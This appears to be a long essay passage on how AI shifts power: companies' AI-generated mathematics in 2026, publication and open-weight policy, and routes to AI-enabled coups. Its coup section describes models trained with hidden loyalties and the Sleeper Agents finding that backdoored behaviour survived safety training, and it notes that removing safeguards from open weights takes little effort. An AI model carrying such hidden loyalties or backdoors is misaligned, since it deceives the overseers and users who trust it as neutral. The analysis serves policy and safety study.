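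In June, before the biggest results but after an OpenAI model settled a famous problem in geometry, a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians published guidelines called the Leiden Declaration. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes the guidelines as an attempt to stop AI from steamrolling their discipline. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes the declaration's central warning that companies may favor questions for their fit with AI methods "rather than their deeper significance to understanding". Researchers who avoid AI, or can't get it, would then be at a disadvantage.

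On September 8 OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, and Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, took it as a sign of growing alarm across the profession. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The proof classifying the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages written over several decades, and no single person can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks it may be no great loss if a whole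 community has to work to interpret an AI's proof.

That is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody understands the proofs, but it doesn't address who decides which proofs the community will spend time on.

On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It had begun training the model only on August 28. OpenAI had already approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they preferred to set up their own body, and OpenAI agreed. AGMAI has nine unpaid members, including the physicist Edward Witten, and no power over any company's decisions. One member, Hairer (2026), says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group is independent because OpenAI takes no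 part in its conversations and members signed nothing that limits what they may say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on September 29, 2026, after more than 600 mathematicians had sent in their views, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is advice for companies that continue anyway. It says they should release significant results as soon as possible, cite earlier work properly, and provide proofs that a computer can check. They should disclose the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, and explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model tried and failed to solve. They should also pay for the work of understanding the results, but let existing nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money.

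A week later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) responded that mathematicians had not asked for this work, called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged them to stop working with OpenAI.

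The company followed the recommendations about presentation and funding, at least in part, but not the recommendation to stop, which would have required it to give up control. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. On October 15 the Simons Foundation, a research charity, announced a joint effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund mathematicians who evaluate AI results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) puts the total at $15 million in money and resources. OpenAI's $5 million is about a third of 1% of the cost of the training run worked out above.

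*Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (Seskir, 2026) describes a warning AGMAI gave on October 25 about companies designating researchers to interpret AI results. AGMAI thought this could restrict the community's agency and pull mathematicians toward the companies' priorities. The next day, OpenAI announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organizing groups to make sense of them. According to Seskir, OpenAI lets these working groups reach their own conclusions, and the groups helped decide how to release the results. OpenAI also acknowledges that its choice of the first conveners affects who takes part first and who gets early access.

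Independence over conclusions is valuable because it lets a group publish its judgment that a proof is wrong or unimportant. But AGMAI warned about which people the company picks and what they end up working on. Independence over conclusions doesn't resolve that concern, because a group that calls a proof unimportant has still spent its autumn on it. OpenAI more or less concedes this in its admission about the conveners.

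Mathematicians posed the long-standing open problems that OpenAI chose from, which partly weakens the complaint that companies choose the problems. The larger effect probably comes afterwards, when a company can redirect the field without giving anyone an order. Hundreds of manuscripts need readers, the charity money goes to people who will read them, and a young mathematician looking for a job can see where the attention is.

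In terms of the six powers, OpenAI chose the questions, owned the computers, held the weights, decided when to publish, and controlled who could use the model. Mathematicians got the finished theorems, which anyone may check and use, so common ownership of findings survived fairly well. But they lost the ability to produce such findings on equal terms. Merton never had to list that ability as a norm because in his day a rival could usually do the same work with pencil and paper.

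Mathematicians disagree about how to respond. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the recommendations of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. They want lasting partnerships with companies, "guided by the mathematics community", and more money for students and early-career researchers. AHM would prefer no partnership. The Harvard position seems more realistic, though it leaves open what the community could do if a company stopped accepting its guidance.

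### What universities can still do

A lot of useful research doesn't need a frontier-scale run. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks and credits Olmo's careful selection and cleaning of training data. "Comparable" is a little generous, since Stanford HAI's chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% on one high-school mathematics competition and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, which means the smaller model made three times as many mistakes. But it costs far less to train. Training a model of that size on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 800,000 chip-hours, or $1.6 million. The university with 500 chips could do it in a little over two months.

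Researchers can do more with even smaller budgets than they tend to think. Pythia-1B, a research model, was originally trained on 64 chips for three days, but Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four chips could reproduce it in 18 days. A doctoral student can test an idea about how training works at that scale, and methods that succeed on small models often carry over to large ones. They don't always, which is why companies run so many experiments. Academics can also study the internals of open-weight models that companies have already paid to train.

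Universities also have things that companies want. Klosowski (2026) argues in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can test whether a model works outside the place where it was built. Hospitals also hold records that they have good reason not to hand over. Klosowski, who runs a company in this business, recommends federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its records, trains a shared model on them, and sends out only the resulting adjustments to the model. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct details of the records from those adjustments, so the method needs extra safeguards. It suits medical problems much better than building AGI, which would take far more computing power than a group of hospitals can spare.

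Academics can also use what the companies sell. Seskir describes a mathematician, Robert Lipshitz, who returned to some neglected questions about knots with a $20-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude. The models did much of the research, and Lipshitz directed them and spent 50 to 100 hours checking and rewriting the proofs. In November OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered free ChatGPT access to up to 200,000 researchers. This is a bargain for most scientists, but it leaves them dependent on a supplier that can change the price, the terms or the model at any time, and that keeps its best model for its own staff for months. Seskir suggests that universities should at least keep ownership of the institutions where they discuss and store results, and write contracts that let them take their work to another supplier.

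### Could falling costs reverse the shift?

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls very quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. If cheaper chips raise the total saving to a factor of four a year, the $1.4 billion run would cost about $350 million after one year, $88 million after two, and $1.4 million after five, when a well-funded university department could afford it.

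Companies benefit from the same savings, though. If the cost of the largest training runs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, the largest run in five years would cost about $110 billion. Even if companies froze their spending at $1.4 billion, a department with a thousandth of that money would stay about five years behind. Five years is a long time in this field; in December 2021, ChatGPT was still almost a year from release.

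Universities could catch up if extra computing power stopped making models much more capable, whether because the useful training text had run out or because the methods had reached a limit. People have regularly predicted this, but it hasn't happened yet. A new method that needed far less computing power might also help, and university researchers could well find it. But if the method worked even better with more chips, the companies would be ahead again as soon as it was published.

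Cheaper computing will probably let universities study older frontier models in increasing detail, but not build new ones. A model a few years old may be good enough for research into how AI models work. It is not much use for stopping a company from gaining an advantage over everyone else, because that advantage comes from being a few years ahead. Universities would need outside money to catch up, most likely from governments that pay for the computers.

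## What publishing AI research spreads, and to whom

If governments bought universities the computers they need, somebody would still have to decide how much of the resulting research to publish. The academic tradition is to publish all of it. That works well for most subjects, but a method for finding flaws in software helps a hospital protect its records and helps a criminal steal them. A laboratory can publish several different things, and the seriousness of the problem depends on who can use them.

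### What a laboratory can be open about

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considered these things separately. He asked how sharing each would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever has such AI to use it for the common good. His verdicts were roughly these:

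| What the laboratory shares | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings and algorithms | Good | Probably bad late in a race, though it makes monopoly less likely |
| Source code | Good, except for things like autonomous weapons | The same as for science |
| Data | Good, if it protects privacy | Much the same, but many datasets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good, if they reveal little else |
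| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may hurry |
| Goals, plans and governance | Good | Good, because it builds trust |

Bostrom thought nearly all the near-term effects of publishing AI research looked good, because copying software costs next to nothing. He was less sure about a law or norm that forced companies to share, since a company that can't profit from one idea may spend less on finding the next.

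His long-term objection to sharing science and code is that it brings competitors closer together. Suppose a laboratory finishes a very capable AI and needs six more months to build and test the controls. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the laboratory can wait and still be ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, some rival may be only weeks behind, and a laboratory that waits loses the lead to someone who may care less about controls. The laboratory has the same problem if the safe version of its AI is much slower than the unsafe one.

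Sharing also makes it less likely that one developer keeps all the benefits, which Bostrom considered an advantage. But he judged closer competition to be bad overall if the main aim is to avoid human extinction or another permanent disaster. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might reasonably disagree, because faster progress could save some of their lives, and even a small share of an enormous fortune would make each of them rich.

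How much sharing helps small groups depends on whether ideas or computers are scarce. In a simple model of Bostrom's, building an AI takes several key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a fixed rate. If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a given idea within five years, a team of 20 has about an 86% chance. If the AI takes three ideas and nobody publishes, the team is about 750 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three in that time. If others have already published two, the team is only about nine times as likely to find the last.

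When computing power is scarce, published ideas don't help a lone researcher much. In 2017, Bostrom thought this scarcity might still spread influence fairly widely, because it seemed harder for one company to gain control of the world's computing power than to happen to discover a crucial algorithm. That was reasonable at the time, but companies held 80% of the AI supercomputing power in the data Pilz and colleagues collected for 2025, so equal access to algorithms would now leave a few companies well ahead.

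A laboratory could also start open and close later, collecting the near-term benefits and avoiding a tight race at the end. But as Bostrom pointed out, a laboratory that can reverse its openness has not promised to share anything. In 2015, for example, Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, said that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. OpenAI now keeps the weights of its best models private.

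In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested that a developer could publish the part of the code that defines a system's goals and hold back the part that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without getting the system. Today's language models don't divide so neatly, because training produces both their goals and their abilities in the same weights. A company can publish the principles it trains a model to follow, but outsiders then need some way to check that the model follows them.

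### The unilateralist's curse

A result stays unpublished only if everyone who has it withholds it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is hard even when everyone means well.

Suppose 20 groups independently discover the same dangerous method. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each group has a 5% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one group publishes. With N groups that each have a probability p of getting it wrong, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if the groups are unselfish and unbiased and their average judgment is excellent, because the most optimistic group can publish without the others' agreement.

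Even a few additional groups make wrongful publication much more likely. In the paper's main example, each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. If the true harm is about as large as a typical error, one group acting alone would wrongly publish 16% of the time. With four groups, at least one would do so about half the time.

Shared judgment changes the odds enormously. If the 20 groups agreed to publish only when a majority was in favor, at least 11 would have to make the same mistake, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion. Even a rule that three groups must be in favor would cut the risk from 64% to about 7.5%. Letting one group decide for all of them would bring it down to 5%, however they picked that group. (Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person decides.)

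These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If all 20 rely on the same faulty risk assessment, they will make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it. Voting also requires the groups to know about each other, and describing the method to the other 19 may itself be the disclosure they are worried about. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who can't confer publish only if the benefits seem to exceed the harms by a good margin, and that they require a larger margin when more groups could act.

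Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of 20 reviewers can block a harmless paper, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 64% of the time. Fitzgerald and colleagues proposed review boards for risky AI research. These boards would do better to vote than to give every member a veto.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favor going along with the group, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.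 They also suggest that scholars used to be so deferential to authority that the curse did some good by counteracting their deference. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that deference has weakened.

What the person acting alone reveals also matters. Ellsberg told voters what their government knew about a war, and they could act on that information. In another of the paper's cases, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. Governments that wanted a hydrogen bomb were best able to use that information. An employee who reveals that an AI company has hidden a dangerous test result is more like Ellsberg, while one who posts the company's weights online is more like the magazine.

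### Physicists and fission in 1939 and 1940

Nuclear physics provides the best-known test of whether scientists who publish openly can restrain themselves. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. The next question was whether each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. If it did, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Several laboratories could test this with modest equipment.

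Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish their neutron results. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined, replying that the proposal was reasonable but came too late because the American press already knew of related work. The physicists in New York then published too. In April Joliot's group estimated in *Nature* that each fission released more than three neutrons, and within days German physicists wrote to their government about nuclear energy and explosives.

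The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had also realized that a chain reaction was possible. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret went better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. Physicists held back important work on plutonium. At Szilard's urging, Fermi also withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made.

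By then France had fallen, and most of the physicists who could have published important results wanted the same side to win. A few editors also handled nearly all their papers. Even so, the lack of new papers was itself a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

AI researchers in 2026 are in a position more like that of physicists in early 1939. They work for competing companies in competing countries, and anyone can post a paper or a set of weights online without asking an editor. Biologists did manage a pause in peacetime, when American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines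 for resuming it. It probably helped that the pause was short and covered everyone, so nobody lost credit for a discovery by taking part. That makes Asilomar a more encouraging precedent for delaying publication than for keeping a method secret permanently.

### Attackers and defenders

Holding a result back makes sense if publication would help attackers more than defenders. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), publication does little extra harm if attackers would have discovered the method anyway or can't use it, and it does a lot of good if a defense exists and the people at risk can adopt it.

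Software flaws often meet these conditions. Attackers may already know about a flaw, and once the manufacturer learns of it, one fix can protect millions of computers. The conditions are harder to meet in biology. A paper on making a virus spread more easily doesn't come with a vaccine, and even after somebody develops one, billions of people need to receive it.

Many AI researchers had taken their views on publication from software security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that researchers can't assume the same is true in AI. A program that writes convincing letters to pensioners, posing as their grandchildren, exploits trust between people, which a software update can't fix. Openness therefore tends to offer less protection in AI than in software.

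Later work mostly supports their caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities can also help attackers find them. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. It remains unclear how to steer research toward defense.

Academic rewards may worsen the balance. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack is easier to present as a discovery because it shows how a trusted system fails. A defense paper has to show that a method withstands every attack the researchers tried, and a single new attack can refute it later. A defense can also weaken other protections, for instance by making a model more robust but worse at protecting privacy. Under Merton's norms, scientists publish to gain recognition, so if attacks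 earn recognition more easily, an open field will tend to produce more of them.

Researchers still have reason to disclose attacks eventually, because defenders can't fix a weakness they don't know about. In software security, researchers often tell the developer first and publish after a delay. This works for a flaw in one company's chatbot, but less well for a general method of making AI more capable, because there is no single developer to tell and no fix to wait for.

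### The case against secrecy

Secrecy also has drawbacks, which can be hard to see from inside a secret project. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had led a research laboratory, described them in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry. He argued that an open society gains more from public criticism of its technology than its adversaries gain from reading about it.

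His central distinction is between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect for their money or reputation. In open science, outsiders can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight, and the side with more power tends to win. Secrecy also lets insiders hide waste and gain status from knowing things others don't. When colleagues see that this works and goes unpunished, they start doing it too.

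Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work for a short time in an emergency, because people who join a new organization from open science bring habits that take a while to decay. This concession matters a great deal for AGI, since a secret project to build it might take no longer than the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb in about three years. The habits of open science could last long enough for the project to succeed, and their decay could then corrupt whoever controls the result.

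The essay also offers little evidence. Open societies have often had the best technology, but they have differed from closed ones in many other ways. Plenty of companies develop products in secret and do very well. Kantrowitz might have replied that customers soon find out whether a company's product works, but they can't check a model that the company uses only for its own research.

Kantrowitz's practical proposal is still useful. He wanted governments to fund cheap, open research on the same subjects as secret programs, done by people with no access to the secrets. He took the idea from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected that a few mathematicians working openly might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if open research could find weaknesses foreign agencies had missed, it could also find ones the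 NSA had missed. Academics who study open-weight models can do something similar for AI, because a company's private model can probably do whatever they find a public model can do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more directly against secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He considered secret training unsafe because only a few people inside the project, busy and invested in its success, would see the evidence on whether the AI had the goals they intended. Many outside scientists who could have spotted a mistake would never hear of that evidence. He considered it unethical because a few executives, and perhaps some officials, would make decisions on behalf of everyone else, who wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

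Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Poor performance is usually obvious, but an unsafe system may work well until it does something terrible. Outside criticism should therefore improve safety more than it improves capability.

Rivals learn what is possible when a breakthrough is announced, which may make them hurry, and a simple formal model of racing teams supports this. Governments also learn when to take over the project, which might be welcome or alarming depending on the government. But announcing a breakthrough reveals much less than releasing a model's weights. An outsider couldn't build the system from the disclosures that Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball asked companies to make in 2024, which covered important new capabilities, the goals companies train their models to follow, and their reasons for thinking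 the models safe.

### Do open weights spread power?

A company that releases a model's weights lets anyone run and change the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source, which includes the training data and code that others would need to replicate the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open source. Academic science would require that others be able to repeat the research, but most open-weight models only let people use its results.

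By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In September, Mozilla estimated the general lag at a little over four months, using data on how long a task a model can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills.

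A lag of a few months can mean a considerable difference in ability. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models do. The task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and the gap would close in under a year if both trends continued. But Mozilla says the gap reopens with every release cycle, so it probably won't close that soon.

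*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Open and closed models will look equal on a test that both now nearly ace. These comparisons also use only released models, so they understate the lead of a company that has a better one in-house.

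For Bostrom's race argument, even a lag of several months is short. His imaginary laboratory needed six months to finish its controls, and a company 93 days ahead of a model that anyone can download would lose its lead about halfway through. (If it had a much better unreleased model it might manage, though outsiders would have no way of knowing.)

Open weights do limit some of the six powers. A user who has downloaded a model doesn't need the developer's permission to run it, and the developer can't cut off access or raise the price. Rival firms can host the same model, which puts pressure on closed companies' prices. Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. Its report also describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a license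 that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. People whom the big companies have little reason to serve become more independent when they can own and adapt a model.

The same freedom removes the developer's control over misuse. A company that runs a closed model can watch for criminals and block their accounts, but once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards.

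A developer could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data before releasing a model. That might make the model less useful to criminals, but much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Anyone with the weights and some computing power could also train the model further on the missing material, for a small fraction of what the original training cost. Several companies release capable open-weight models, and each decides alone what to leave out, so the unilateralist's curse applies. People who want help with an attack will download whichever capable model had the least careful developer.

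The main objection to open weights as a check on power is that whoever owns the most computers still dominates. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight chips. The university with 500 chips from the earlier example can run 62 copies, while a company with 290,000 chips can run 36,250 copies of the same model. This gap mattered less when AI systems mostly answered questions, because a professor could ask only a limited number. It matters more now that copies can work as programmers and researchers, since the company effectively has a staff more than 500 times as large as the university's.

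Open weights would therefore make it hard for one company to decide who may use AI at all, but they wouldn't stop that company from getting far more out of it than anyone else by running it at a larger scale. Users of open models also depend on somebody continuing to pay for them. Before each new release, the company may decide that secrecy is more profitable, or a government may forbid the release. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

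### Which kinds of openness to ask for

Openness about capabilities, goals and safety methods checks power with the least risk of misuse. If a company has to disclose that its private model can now do most of its research, legislators and rivals learn something they badly need to know, while criminals learn almost nothing useful. The main drawback is that rivals may speed up, but that seems worth accepting because competitors already watch each other closely and hire each other's staff, while the public has neither source of information.

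Most scientific papers should stay open, since critics can find errors in them and small groups need the ideas. The exceptions are results that give attackers something they couldn't easily find themselves and that defenders can't quickly counter. Several reviewers should vote on these cases, and delaying publication will often be enough.

The hardest decision is whether to publish a model's weights. When similar models are already available, one more release adds little danger and some useful competition. Releasing the weights of the world's most capable model would do more to break a monopoly than any other kind of openness, but nobody could undo it if it turned out badly. It would also do little to spread ownership of computers, so the case for it looks weak at present. The case would be stronger if one developer were about to take a permanent lead and no government could restrain it.

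Companies write their own disclosures, so other experts need to be able to test a claim that a private model is safe or isn't yet very capable, as Merton's scientists test each other's results. That requires giving independent evaluators access to unreleased models and legally protecting employees who contradict the official account. Even then, an accurate warning helps only if voters, courts or rival governments can still act on it. How long they have depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into other kinds of power.

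## How control of advanced AI could become power over everyone else

A lead in AI gives its holder power over other people mainly by making their help unnecessary. Presidents, generals and company owners have always needed other people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse, work badly or leave. Someone with enough capable AI might not need them.

### The help that rulers need

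In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), the philosopher David Hume was surprised that a few people so easily govern the many, who are always stronger. He concluded that every government, even a despotic one, depends on opinion. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to keep his own guards persuaded.

In March 1920, troops opposed to Germany's new republic occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. Ministry officials ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the city. Kapp gave up after four days. In Moscow in August 1991, several of the most powerful ministers in the Soviet government tried to seize control, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within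 three days. Both groups of plotters lacked the cooperation of people they needed, who were officials and workers in Berlin and enough soldiers in Moscow.

People don't always refuse. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Soldiers often join whichever side they expect to win. But plotters still have to recruit people, and every recruit might talk, so a plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With ten people, it is about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence each other.

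In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. AI systems that worked as their owners intended wouldn't build their own following or object to an order out of conscience. A ruler who replaced officials and soldiers with them would remove the people most able to stop an abuse of power.

### AI-enabled coups

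Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risk factors in *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, April 2025): AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

An AI workforce loyal to one leader could come about without anyone planning a coup. A government might automate its offices to save money, and its army to keep up with a rival's. If the systems obey whoever is at the top, the leader will have a staff that carries out illegal orders as readily as legal ones. The danger comes from building the systems to obey this way more than from automation itself. Systems that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better check on a leader than human soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed.

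A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Because everyone else believes the system is neutral, a government might buy it and use it in important roles. Few people would have to know about the loyalty, because a small team can train a model, and nobody can find a loyalty by reading billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. If companies use their current models to build the next ones, the loyalty could also pass from one generation to another.

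Some evidence suggests that a hidden disposition could survive ordinary safety work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well except when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the bad behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. The behaviors were simple, though, and the researchers had planted them on purpose. A loyalty that had to guide complicated decisions for years without anyone noticing would be much harder to build.

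If a few people have exclusive access to far stronger AI than anyone else, they might have better plans, more persuasive messages and stronger cyber capabilities than the institutions meant to restrain them. A mild and well-intentioned case occurred in 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems first. That was probably sensible, but it let one private company decide who could defend themselves.

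A head of government is best placed to acquire a loyal AI workforce, because the government already commands the army and the civil service. Company insiders are best placed to build secret loyalties into AI systems, because they train them. Either could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Moving AGI research from companies to the state would therefore put training under more official supervision, but it would also bring those systems closer to the people who command the armed forces. Universities have no army, and their habit of publishing makes exclusive access harder to keep, so they would be safer in both respects if they could build such systems at all.

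No one has yet staged a coup using AI in place of the people whose cooperation a coup normally needs. Doing so would require AI that can do most of the work of officials, and either machines that can do the work of soldiers or some way to keep human soldiers from intervening. AI can write software, but it is still far from being able to occupy a capital. The argument for worrying early is that institutions may hand these jobs to AI one at a time, each for an ordinary reason, and that the check people provide by being able to refuse orders will be hard to restore once they have been replaced.

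### When nobody needs your work

A second route to concentrated power is slower and needs no plot. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare it to what happens in oil-rich countries. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because its income doesn't depend on their work. They expect AI to have a similar effect in every country that automates most of its work.

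The change would begin in companies, which might first stop hiring junior staff because AI does their work more cheaply, then automate the jobs above them, level by level. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) calls this "pyramid replacement". Income that used to go to workers would go to whoever owns the AI, and governments would have to tax those owners instead. Governments would then lose a selfish reason to provide schools, hospitals and political rights, because these would no longer pay for themselves by producing workers and taxpayers. Governments might still provide them out of decency, or because voters insist.

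Governments depend heavily on people's work for revenue, and advanced AI could reduce that dependence. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of US federal revenue, based on Congressional Budget Office figures. Some of that was tax on investment income, but most was tax on people's work.

The comparison depends partly on whether oil makes governments less democratic, which political scientists dispute. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, once many governments had taken over their oil industries and kept far more of the money. If they are right, a state that owned the AI companies would be at greater risk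 of becoming less democratic than one that only taxed them.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they come first. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so the state still depended on them.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. They mostly don't work or serve in the army, yet they receive a large share of public spending in most rich democracies, and politicians are afraid to annoy them. Votes can evidently protect people whose labor nobody needs. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to be old one day too, while the owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to support an unemployed population, since they wouldn't expect to become ordinary citizens.

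### The gradual loss of influence

Drago and Laine mostly worry about powerful people who stop needing everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the powerful might lose control too. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for over a century, so businesses have had to produce things that ordinary people want and can afford. If AI systems do the work and also make more of the buying and investment decisions, businesses could prosper while serving people less and less.

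Each step toward relying on AI could be reasonable for the person taking it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A minister who relies on AI advice gets better laws passed than one who refuses it. Together, these steps would make it harder for any person to change the direction of society, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

Culture might change in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues note that a harmful ideology has always needed living people to spread it, which has limited how much it could harm those people. AI systems could sustain such an ideology without that limit.

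The paper describes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say over what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. The early signs could be misleading. In one simple model, wages rise at first because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, then collapse shortly before full automation. People's pay would therefore give them the least reason to object when objecting would work best.

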